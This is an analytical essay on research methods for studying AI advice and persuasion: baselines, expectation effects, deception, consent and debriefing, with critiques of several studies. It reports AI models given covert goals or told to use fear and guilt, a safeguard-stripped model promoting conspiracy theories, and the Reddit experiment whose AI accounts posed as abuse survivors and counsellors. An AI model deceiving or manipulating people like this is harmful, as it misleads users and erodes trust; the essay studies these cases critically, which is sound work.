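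Some participants may not have read the description properly. In an online follow-up with 90 people, Kloft and colleagues gave everyone the negative description and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The participants who had to answer these questions no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall. A researcher who discloses that an advisor is useless should therefore test whether participants understood this, and then ask how accurate they expect the advisor to be.

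More recent experiments have reproduced the raised expectations but not the better performance. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them that in two of three rounds an AI was assisting it. They even staged a small connection error to make this convincing, and nobody reported suspecting deception when asked. The results of the three studies were:

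| Study | Expected, no AI | Expected, sham AI | Actual, no AI | Actual, sham AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 21.1 of 40 puzzles | 24.4 of 40 | 60.8% right | 61.2% right |
| Kloft and colleagues | 130 of 200 letters* | 142 of 200* | 89.4% right | 90.1% right |
| von Felten and colleagues | 3.6 on a 7-point scale | 5.6 | 5.54 bits per second | 5.57 and 5.60 |

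*Average of participants' estimates before and after the task.

The mouse study doesn't refute Kloft and colleagues' result, because it had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but the difference in response times was only about 0.12 standard deviations. *Beyond expectations* (2026) tested older adults and didn't involve AI. People given a positive suggestion also expected and perceived benefits but didn't perform better. A negative suggestion did affect performance, unlike the negative description of the AI.

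Robin Welsch, one of the researchers behind the first two AI studies, concludes in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI. This is plausible for studies that rely on users' ratings, but the evidence is much weaker for measured performance. The evidence for decisions may fall between the two. Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking* reports that people with high expectations of a sham technology made riskier choices. However, von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling a statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much of its advice they took.

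#### Why an active control isn't enough

An active control is a baseline group that does something comparable to the treatment instead of nothing. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* explains that this rules out a placebo effect only if both groups expect the same improvement. For instance, some researchers have found that action video games improve attention more than slower games played for the same amount of time, but players may simply have expected a fast game to sharpen their attention. The paper investigated this by surveying two groups of 200 people about what they would expect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Placebo Effect Largely Ignored in Psychological Intervention Studies*.

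An unrelated chat has the same weakness when used as a baseline for persuasion. A chat about gardening may take as long as a debate about a road charge, but people don't expect it to change their minds about the charge. Researchers can describe both conversations to a separate group beforehand, ask how much each would change people's views, and revise the baseline until the answers are similar. In an advice study, they can ask how accurate people expect each advisor to be.

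As with length and speed, whether expectations should match depends on the question. A study of a released model's total influence should leave them unmatched, because the model's reputation is part of its influence.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two groups match. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements and a control chatbot as about equally likeable and convincing. The paper takes this as a sign that participants were unaware of the influence. But with 53 participants, a difference must be at least about 0.4 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, and people can like two chatbots equally while noticing that one is influencing them. It is better to decide in advance the largest difference that would be harmless, and then check that the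 confidence interval excludes anything larger.

### Advice that gives itself away

Random advice can be so implausible that people realise it is worthless. If a forecaster expects 100 grant applications and the advice is 900, ignoring it shows only that the forecaster noticed something was wrong. This problem appears in the data as less weight given to the most extreme advice. Even plausible advice loses credibility if participants learn the right answers and see that the advisor was wrong, and they then give less weight to all advice as the trials go on.

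Nasir and colleagues avoided obvious blunders by having their Connect 4 robot recommend the second-best move when it was supposed to give bad advice. Its first suggestion was always the best move, because many players know that the centre column is a good place to start. These choices kept the advice believable, but second-best moves in Connect 4 are still fairly good, so the robot was a poor advisor rather than a null one.

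Discarding absurd numbers can make random advice informative in the same way. Suppose the true number of applications is 120, and a researcher draws advice at random but keeps only figures between 80 and 160. The advice will average 120, so a participant who first guessed 200 would become more accurate by moving towards it. Centring the range on each participant's first answer avoids this.

Researchers can ask a separate group to rate how plausible each recommendation is. They should also report results for the first trial separately, because at that point participants haven't seen the advisor fail. If influence is strong on the first trial and gone by the tenth, the average over all ten won't match the influence on either trial.

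### Drift, unequal effort and dropout

Hidden operators get tired or start to improvise, even after careful training, and a prompted model may abandon its assigned position or change when the company updates it. Either way, the replies may change in length, in tone or in how closely they follow the instructions, within a conversation or over the study. People who don't know the hypothesis should read a sample of transcripts from each condition and week and count the departures from the instructions. Running all the conditions at the same time also helps, because a model update then affects every group.

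Deleting the conversations that went wrong creates the same bias as excluding doubters. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who argued well may have been more likely to make the model give up its assigned answer. Removing their conversations would leave the people who were easier to persuade.

Groups can also differ in what they have to do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants in the advice groups said how much of a £97 prize they would donate, then chatted, then made their final decision. The control group decided straight away. Since people tend to stick to answers they have already given, the initial question could have hidden a small effect of the advice on donations. Asking half the control group the same question before they decide would show whether it mattered.

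A more tiring or annoying condition will also lose more people. Suppose 200 people start a debate with an AI, and they would move 6 points on average if they all stayed. If 30 people who wouldn't have moved at all leave in annoyance, the remaining 170 average 1,200 / 170 = 7.1 points. A difference in completion rates between conditions can reveal this problem. Researchers should try to get a final answer even from people who leave early, and recalculate the result assuming the missing people didn't move.

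It's better to prevent the problem by making the conditions similarly demanding. Researchers can check whether they are with a short workload questionnaire. In the mouse study, average workload was between 36 and 39 out of 100 in all three rounds.

### Answers that move by themselves

People rarely give exactly the same rating twice. Suppose they rate a policy, do nothing for ten minutes and rate it again. Their opinions haven't changed, but the differences between their two ratings follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. Upward and downward movements cancel out, so the average signed movement is zero. The average absolute movement, which ignores direction, is

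10 × √(2/π) ≈ 8.0 points

A study could therefore report that people "moved 8 points on average" after talking to an AI that had no effect on them. (If each rating separately had a standard deviation of 10, with independent fluctuations, the differences would have one of 14.1 and the average absolute movement would be 11.3.)

Absolute movement also hides much of a real effect. If everyone's opinion shifts towards the advisor by the same amount, and the fluctuations stay the same, the averages are:

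| True shift | Average signed movement | Average absolute movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 20.2 |

A real shift of 5 points raises the absolute figure by only 1 point. Subtracting a no-contact group's absolute movement would remove the 8 points of noise but underestimate the effect by 80%. An advisor that only made people more careless, raising the standard deviation from 10 to 15, would add 4 points to the absolute figure without persuading anyone.

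Researchers sometimes report absolute change because an AI pushes some people up and others down. They can instead count movement towards the AI's recommendation as positive and movement away from it as negative. If the AI made no clear recommendation, they can compare the spread of the changes with and without the AI. If the changes have a standard deviation of 12 points among people who talked to the AI and 10 among people who didn't, the AI's effects have a standard deviation of about √(12² − 10²) = 6.6 points, assuming they are unrelated to the ordinary fluctuations.

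Regression to the mean can still distort signed movement when researchers select people with extreme answers. Suppose ratings average 50 and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.8. A group selected for low first ratings, averaging 25, should average 50 + 0.8 × (25 − 50) = 30 the second time, a rise of 5 points without any advice. Researchers can subtract the movement of a no-contact group selected in the same way, or select people using an earlier rating and measure change from a new one.

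### A checklist for published studies

- Did the researchers ask every group what they thought was advising them, before revealing the truth?
- Does the result hold when the analysis includes doubters and failed conversations?
- Could participants guess the result the researchers wanted, and did they have a reason, such as pay for accuracy, not to supply it?
- Did people expect the same accuracy or benefit from the baseline as from the real advisor, if the comparison requires it?
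- Was the advice plausible, and is there a separate result for the first trial?
- Did anyone check the transcripts for departures from the instructions?
- Did the groups do equally demanding tasks, and did similar shares of them finish?
- Do the figures show movement towards the advice or absolute change, and how much did people move without any advice?

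## Consent, deception and debriefing

Many of the baselines described so far work only if participants believe something false, such as that random advice is genuine or that a machine is writing what a person types. These beliefs can lead people into bad decisions, and people who later learn the truth may distrust the next study they join. Researchers therefore need to weigh what each deception adds to a study against the harm it can do, and to know which designs work without deception.

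### What researchers hide

The table ranks four common deceptions from least to most harmful, according to what participants could lose or go on believing if nobody told them the truth.

| What participants don't know | Likely harm | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes are invented | Wasted effort and feeling foolish | Giving up real money and not getting it back |
| A person is typing the machine's messages | Telling a stranger something they would have told only a machine | Private subjects, or recordings |
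| The advice is random | A wrong belief or a bad decision | Health, money and other choices outside the study |
| The AI has a hidden goal | A wrong belief that somebody chose and argued for | Real political or personal beliefs, or appeals to fear and guilt |

A hidden goal ranks last because it pushes everyone the same way and supplies arguments that people may repeat to others. But the topic of the advice can easily reverse the order. Random advice about the dose of a real medicine would be far worse than the hidden goal in Yazan and colleagues' study. Their assistant was secretly instructed to argue that expert estimates were exaggerated, but the estimates concerned a fictional city, so nobody could act on what they came to believe.

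Researchers can also mislead people by withholding information. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI, which is fairly mild, because people in that position know they are missing this information. The omission is more serious when participants have no reason to think anything is missing. Yazan and colleagues call their own study "deception by omission" for this reason.

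### Professional and legal rules

The American Psychological Association's Ethics Code (Standard 8, reprinted in Texas State University's *Research Ethics*) allows deception only if a study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest alternative is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive participants about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when each participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data.

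That last right can bias the results in the same way as dropout, so researchers should report how many people withdrew from each condition.

US federal regulations let an ethics board approve a consent form that omits information, or waive consent altogether. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists the conditions: the research involves no more than minimal risk, the omission or waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, the study couldn't practicably be done without it, and participants get the missing information afterwards whenever possible.

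The other route is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults. These must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. If the study deceives participants about its nature or purpose, they must first agree to being unaware of it or misled about it.

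This exemption would easily cover a judgement task with random advice about coloured dots, but probably not a study in which an AI uses fear to change people's real political views.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of AI assistants with hidden incentives, the consent form said that the researchers would not describe all the details up front. Participants could learn from this that information was being withheld, but not that they might be given false information. The form would be clearer if it also warned them of that possibility.

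#### The norm in experimental economics

Many economics laboratories and journals reject deception entirely, because economics experiments depend on participants believing that their choices will pay what the instructions promise. Lying to participants makes a study easier to design, but it also makes them distrust other researchers who recruit them later.

Critics reply that this damage may be small. In 2008, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter reported an experiment in which they deceived some participants, told them so, and invited everyone to a later study. Deception affected who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. But Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch reported in 2020 that past deception and present suspicion had little effect on behaviour in standard economic games. Psychologists also argue that a complete ban on deception would leave some questions unanswered, including how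 people treat a worthless advisor they believe in.

The economists' worry seems especially relevant to online advice studies, because people on recruitment platforms may take part in dozens of experiments, and someone who has been given several fake AI advisors may doubt a real one.

### Two studies with consent and debriefing

Jones and colleagues had AI advisors argue for right and wrong answers. In the consent form, they told participants that some deception was necessary and promised a full explanation. In the instructions, they described the source as "an advisor" that might not always be correct, but did not mention that it was a language model or had an assigned position. Afterwards, they disclosed both facts, listed the correct answer to every question, asked for comments and gave a contact address.

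The list of answers mattered most for the students who received no feedback during the experiment. Without it, they might have left with up to five false beliefs about physics or probability. Correcting these beliefs was straightforward because every question had a correct answer.

The consent form's warning about deception may have made people more suspicious of the advisor. In the first experiment, students whose advisor had been right on all four introductory questions still gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7 when asked whether any wrong statements came from instructions to mislead. There was no comparison group without the warning, so it is unclear how much the warning reduced reliance on the advisor.

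Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, invented much more. Their Google DeepMind study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and tested whether an AI with a covert goal could change beliefs and behaviour:

- In the policy experiments, participants heard that local civic non-profits were partners in the study and could donate part of a bonus to one. The non-profits didn't exist.
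- In the finance experiments, people thought they were testing an investment platform. The funds were fictitious, and so was the "Historical Market Replay" that supposedly decided the return on an extra bonus.
- In the health experiments, people chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial.

The researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window during the policy experiments to stop them from looking up the non-profits. This protected the cover story, but it also kept participants from checking the AI's claims. The study may therefore overstate how much the AI would influence someone who could use a search engine.

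An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Akbulut and colleagues argue that inducing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible, so they used small "ostensible" harms. Inventing the supplements protected participants, since nobody could buy the riskier one. But the policies were real, and included work requirements for Medicaid (the US health programme for people on low incomes) and police use of facial recognition. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt. By the ranking above, these hidden instructions were a more serious deception than the imaginary charities.

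Participants finished with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz on the explanation. The quiz is a good idea because many people skip text at the end of a survey, but it tests only whether participants understood the explanation. Researchers would have to ask for the rating again to find out whether participants' views on Medicaid had returned to where they started.

Yazan and colleagues did not debrief participants. They judged the risk low because the city, its flood barrier and the budget were fictional, and they had told participants so. This argument is reasonable for beliefs about the city, but it doesn't cover what people might conclude about experts or AI assistants in general. The American Psychological Association's 1982 principle, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, gives investigators who withhold information a special responsibility to check that no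 damage follows.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), researchers linked to the University of Zurich experimented on people without their consent between November 2024 and March 2025. They used AI accounts to post on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

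Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the researchers set up 34 accounts, but Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of them within two weeks. The accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Success meant winning a "delta", the symbol that forum users award to a comment that changes their view.

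According to the moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second language model guessed the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the people the accounts replied to, using their posting histories.

The researchers told that second model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Jones and colleagues also told their models that participants had agreed to temporary deception, which was true in their study.

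#### Ethical review and the university's response

An ethics committee at the university reviewed the project in 2024 and called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It recommended that the researchers give a better justification, tell participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. These recommendations weren't legally binding. The moderators say that the researchers later switched from arguments based on values, which the committee had reviewed, to personalised ones without consulting it again. The American code, reprinted in LibreTexts' *APA Code of Ethics*, requires psychologists to follow the research protocol their institution approved. The code doesn't bind researchers in Zurich, but the principle is common.

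The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators filed a complaint, then told the forum in late April. The chair of the committee replied to the complaint that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the project had produced important insights at minimal risk.

Within days, Reddit announced "formal legal demands". The university then said that it was investigating and that the researchers had decided not to publish. It added that the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The university also told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study afterwards. The researchers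 have remained anonymous.

#### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, and that earlier studies used artificial settings and paid participants. They said that asking for consent would have hidden how people respond to malicious actors, who don't ask for it. They also said that they had reviewed every comment for harm, and that 10 to 15 posts a day were negligible on a forum that receives 7,000 a day. They later apologised.

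Their point about realism is partly right, because none of the consent-based experiments in the earlier sections show what happens when people don't know they are in a study. But people on r/changemyview ask strangers to change their minds, so they expected persuasion, though not from an AI that invented personal experiences to support its arguments.

Those invented experiences also limit what the study could show. A reader who gives weight to an apparent first-hand account of abuse is responding sensibly. A high rate of deltas could therefore mean that the AI argued well, that readers deferred to it, or that they reasonably believed false testimony. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* adds that the study did not control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts.

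The safeguards were weaker than they sound. Munger points out in *do not worry about ethical implications* that the protocol called for a researcher to review each comment "before or shortly after" it appeared, so a harmful comment could have been public before anyone checked it. The share of posts is also a poor measure of harm. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, told her followers that the experiment had damaged the forum, because its members may no longer trust that they are talking to people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes this and other criticism.

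The moderators said they would have refused permission. A likely refusal is a reason not to run the study, so it doesn't make consent impracticable in the sense that the American rules require. The researchers could have looked for a community willing to let its members opt in, perhaps by agreeing that some replies over the next six months might be experimental, without knowing when they would appear. Members might have been warier than usual, and those who opted in might have differed from those who didn't, but the study would still have been much closer to ordinary life than a paid survey.

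### Does debriefing undo a false belief?

The best direct evidence comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had a language model argue for it or against it. The people who heard arguments for the theory then had a second conversation, in which the AI told them that it had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Average belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

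| Model | After arguments for the theory | Change during the debriefing | Final position compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −19.2 | −5.8 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −15.4 | −3.2 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because the figures come from separate estimates.)

The debriefing more than reversed the average effect, leaving belief in the theories lower than before the first conversation, so it must also have persuaded people of something new. That did little harm here, because a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. After an experiment about Medicaid, the same overshoot would leave people with a political opinion the researchers had given them.

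The debriefing was a detailed conversation about each person's own theory, and a standard paragraph of text may work less well. Participants answered straight afterwards, when they had just learned which answer the researchers thought was right, so their answers may overstate the debriefing's effect. The arguments for the theory had also increased belief in other conspiracy theories that the AI never mentioned, and a rebuttal of specific claims may not correct those beliefs. Researchers who induce false beliefs should ask at least some participants about them again weeks later.

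Telling participants that information was false does not always undo its effects. In a 1975 experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them random feedback on their performance. Even after learning that the feedback was random, people who had received good scores rated their own ability higher than people who had received bad ones. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions can outlast the evidence for them. After a study with a random advisor, it would make sense to also explain why participants may still feel that its advice was good.

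Some beliefs can't be corrected on the day of the study. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the researchers told participants whether their persuader was a human or an AI and gave them the right answers to every question except the forecasts, which couldn't be checked until two weeks later. They could have sent participants those answers later. People who leave a study early can miss the debriefing, so researchers should send it to everyone who started.

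### Random advice about health and money

Suppose a random advisor recommends that someone with €10,000 in savings move half of it into a risky fund. If they give this advice a weight of 0.4, they move €2,000. If the fund then falls by 30%, they lose €600, far more than a survey pays. A hypothetical task avoids the immediate loss, but people may apply what they learned to their own savings. With health advice, they might stop a treatment or ignore a symptom before anyone debriefs them.

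Using invented products removes most of this danger. But participants know nothing about an invented supplement except what the study tells them, so they have less reason to resist bad advice than they would with a familiar medicine.

Alternatively, researchers can randomly assign people to one of two recommendations that an independent expert considers acceptable, and measure the pass-through. Even someone who follows the advice completely then makes an acceptable choice. But acceptable recommendations tend to be close together, and if the difference between them halves, the study needs about four times as many participants to measure pass-through as precisely.

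### What hidden operators report

Deception can also trouble the people who carry it out. In *We Are the Robots*, Samuelsson-Gamboa, Thunberg and colleagues (2025) drew on the literature and first-person accounts by two experienced operators to identify several ethical tensions in the work. Two accounts are too few to show how common these tensions are.

Manavi, Carros and colleagues describe in *Wizard of Oz* how they used a web page to control Pepper, a humanoid robot, in care homes. They often did this to impress older residents, and found that people kept talking to the robot and even came to like it. They worry that this amounts to manipulation. They also took over when Pepper couldn't understand young girls' voices, which seemed kinder than letting the robot fail, because the failures frustrated the children and could feel like discrimination.

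Their solution is to sit in the same room, where residents and staff can see the computer, and to explain which parts of the robot's behaviour come from a person. They also think users should know whether the operator sees video, a transcript or nothing. They cite two studies in which revealing the operator did not significantly change behaviour. One is the Connect 4 study described earlier, where few people believed the robot when it said a human controlled it, so it is weak evidence that disclosure doesn't affect behaviour.

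Operators need to give informed consent too. They should know beforehand that they will mislead people, and be able to stop. The same applied to the human advisors in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, who were participants themselves and sometimes had to defend wrong answers to strangers.

### Designs without deception

The simplest honest design is to tell people that the advice is random. But this measures how people treat an advisor they know is worthless, which may be a poor guide to how they treat one they trust.

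If participants agree in advance that they might be misled, the researcher can still use a false description. This makes the deception more acceptable but doesn't remove it. Asking for this agreement can also make participants suspicious, and the people who refuse may differ from those who join. Suppose 20% of people refuse, and they would have moved only 2 points towards the advisor, while the rest move 10. The study would report 10 points, although the average for everyone would have been 8.4. Researchers can reduce suspicion by asking for agreement when people join a participant pool, so that it covers a year of studies and doesn't single one out.

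Researchers can also make a true statement about a pool of advisors, as in the earlier example of mixing coin flips with an AI that is right on 80% of two-option questions. Participants know how likely they are to get the random advisor, but not which advisor they have. The rarer the random advisor is, the more participants can reasonably trust the advice, but the larger the study has to be:

| Chance of getting the random advisor | Accuracy participants should expect | Participants needed for 100 to get the random advisor |
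|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 1,000 |
| 25% | 72.5% | 400 |
| 50% | 65% | 200 |

The 10% version needs far fewer participants if the advisor is chosen again at random for each question. If 100 people answer 30 questions each, they will see random advice about 300 times in total. The remaining drawback is that the warning may make people more suspicious than a 10% chance warrants.

The stated chance of getting an incompetent advisor has to match the real one. A researcher could truthfully say that nine of the ten advisors in a pool are competent, then give the incompetent one to half the participants. Participants would assume they had a one-in-ten chance of getting it, so the study would still have deceived them.

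## What persuasion evaluations of frontier models compare against

The largest recent evaluations of AI persuasion compare a model either with an unrelated activity, to measure its total influence, or with another source of persuasion, to measure how much the model adds. None included a null advisor, so none can directly separate deference from justified updating. The other conclusions they support depend heavily on the baseline.

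### Unrelated chats and videos

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models in three experiments with 42,357 British participants, or 76,977 counting repeat participation. This study is separate from Hackenburg's comparison with competitive debaters, described earlier. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for it.

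Most of the control group chatted with an AI about one of eight non-political topics, such as dogs, cats, working from home or Android phones. In the first experiment, a fifth of the control group read a non-political message instead. Using eight topics reduces the risk that one odd topic distorts the baseline, the concern Porter and Velez raised about placebos.

Compared with this control group, GPT-4.5 moved people 10.5 points towards its side. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them 11.8 points, and the August 2024 version moved them 8.6. One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

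Any result measured against an unrelated chat, including GPT-4.5's 10.5 points, combines the effects of good reasons, of learning which side the AI favours, and of any wish to please the researchers.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used an unrelated video as its placebo. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, chatbots argued about a $15 minimum wage or about letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition. In the first experiment, four models raised the share of people who supported in-state tuition for these immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points. They raised the share who opposed the $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points.

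The minimum-wage baseline includes some participants who were meant to watch a video of a person arguing against the increase. A technical fault showed them a blank page instead, so Chen and colleagues moved them into the placebo group. This shouldn't bias the result, because chance determined who got the blank page, but the baseline now mixes people who watched an unrelated video with people who watched nothing.

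The effects in the two papers aren't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues counted people who ended up on the model's side of a five-point scale, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far the average rating moved, in points out of 100. A 20-percentage-point increase in supporters therefore isn't twice as much persuasion as a 10-point shift in the average rating.

Comparisons between models in the same experiment are more reliable, because the baseline cancels out. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two versions of GPT-4o directly, the newer one moved people 3.5 points further, and a different control group would not have changed that figure. A developer can therefore test whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one without deciding which baseline is right. The comparison doesn't show whether the new model gives better reasons or people defer to it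 more.

### Messages, advertisements and one-sided cards

Some evaluations compare the model with another attempt to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6.

In both cases, a short text achieved about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. The remaining third includes the effects of the model's replies to objections and any rapport, but also of more material, since conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The baseline also doesn't measure how much of the text's effect was justified.

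#### Campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with the kind of advertisement political campaigns already use. On immigration, a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for the lower fees increased support by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for the chatbots. This comparison helps show whether chatbots would give campaigns a more powerful tool.

The chatbots' 6.8-point lead over the video could come from differences in length or interactivity, so it isn't evidence that AI argues better than people do. The chatbots typically produced 614 words per conversation, while the video would have contained between 75 and 150 at an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute. Participants also typed replies to the chatbot, which may have made them think harder about the subject.

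The survey also required people to sit through the format they were assigned. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long political discussion with an AI outside a survey. An advertisement that reaches a million people could easily change more minds than a more persuasive chatbot that few people use.

The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because the fault with the video left the experiment without a human group. Chen and colleagues instead used a result from their earlier study, in which a human advertisement had an effect of 9.7 percentage points. Reweighting that study's participants to resemble the new ones reduced the effect to 5.9 points. The models' lead over the human advertisement is 7.7 points with the adjusted figure and 3.9 with the original.

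That is a large adjustment, given that Chen and colleagues describe the differences between the two groups of participants as small. Reweighting also usually makes an estimate less precise, but here the standard error halved, from 1.6 points to 0.8. The models probably beat the advertisement, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues' second experiment tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and had no human group. The researchers reasoned that the older models had already beaten the human advertisements.

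#### Cards that argue one side

Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro used a stronger baseline. Akbulut and colleagues had the control group turn over six cards that favoured one side of a policy, one of two investment funds or one of two health supplements. The other participants discussed the same choice with one of two versions of the model for at least five exchanges. Both versions had a covert goal, but the researchers told one to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive people or invent information.

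Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of change. People who started on the advisor's side (or exactly in the middle) "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. People who started on the other side "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper's appendix, with the odds ratio against the cards in brackets:

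| Outcome | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

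An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the manipulative model and 328 didn't, which gives odds of 0.96. In the card group, 99 did and 489 didn't, which gives odds of 0.20. The odds ratio is 4.76, although the share of people who strengthened their belief was only about 2.9 times as large with the model as with the cards.

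An odds ratio of 1 means that the model influenced people about as much as six one-sided cards did, not that it had no influence. The ratio of 0.73 in health means that the model without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did.

##### Why the model looked weak in health

The manipulative model strengthened beliefs most often in health (59%) and least often in finance (49%). Akbulut and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it was most effective in finance and least effective in health, because they judge by odds ratios that compare the model with the cards. The cards strengthened beliefs in 58% of people in health but only 17% in finance.

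The odds ratios depend heavily on the baseline. If the health cards had been only as persuasive as the finance cards, the manipulative model's odds ratio in health would have been 7.0 instead of 1.04. If the finance cards had been as persuasive as the health cards, its odds ratio in finance would have been 0.71, and the model would have seemed less persuasive than the cards.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were strong because participants saw them as reviews from a focus group. One review of a sleeping tablet began "Out cold in 15 minutes!" The finance cards summarised analysts' opinions, and the policy cards summarised search results. People may find a customer's experience more convincing than an analyst's caution. The finance task may also have weakened the cards' effect, since many people think it sensible to split their money between two funds and would need a lot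 of persuading to put nearly all of it in one.

The model was probably also worse at discussing health. Participants rated its knowledge at about 3 out of 5 in health and above 4 in the other two domains, and they found it more repetitive in health. The version without manipulative instructions flipped 41% of people in health, its lowest rate in any domain. The evidence therefore doesn't show that people are safer from AI persuasion about health than about money, and a different set of cards could have produced the opposite ranking.

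##### What the cards leave out

Both groups received one-sided material, so comparing them removes much of the effect of learning one side's case. Some of that effect remains because the model could add arguments that weren't on the cards. The difference between the groups also includes the effects of conversation, tailoring and trust in the AI.

No group answered twice without reading anything, so an unknown share of the flips, such as moves from 51 to 49, is ordinary fluctuation.

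The model also affected some actions. In the policy experiments, 34% of the card group agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39% and 40% of those who talked to the two versions of the model. In finance, 52% of the card group put bonus money into their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% of the model groups. In health, the model had no detectable effect on actions. These results make it less likely that people were only moving a slider to please the researcher, but people can act out of deference as readily as for good reasons.

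Participants often failed to notice that the model was one-sided. In the policy experiments, they rated it an average of 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, and 3.5 when it had instructions to manipulate them. Some of the change in their views may have been reasonable given this mistaken impression, since a balanced advisor's arguments deserve more weight than an advocate's.

### A balanced assistant

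*The Hidden Puppet Master* used a baseline closer to an ordinary chatbot. Its 1,035 participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In the two baseline conditions, the assistant had instructions to give balanced pros and cons and let people decide. In the other four, it had a hidden incentive, either harmful (such as making the user dependent on it) or beneficial. Half of the conditions of each kind also gave the assistant personal information about the user.

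The balanced assistant matches the steering assistant in topic, format and underlying model. Subtracting its effect from the steering assistant's would remove the influence of discussing the question with an AI and hearing both sides, leaving what the hidden incentive added, including one-sided arguments and emotional pressure. But a balanced assistant isn't a null advisor, because the pros and cons it presents can be informative.

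However, the paper gives the average change in belief only for all six conditions combined. That figure, 15.7 points in absolute terms, includes ordinary fluctuations. Readers can't tell from it whether the steering assistants moved people further than the balanced ones did.

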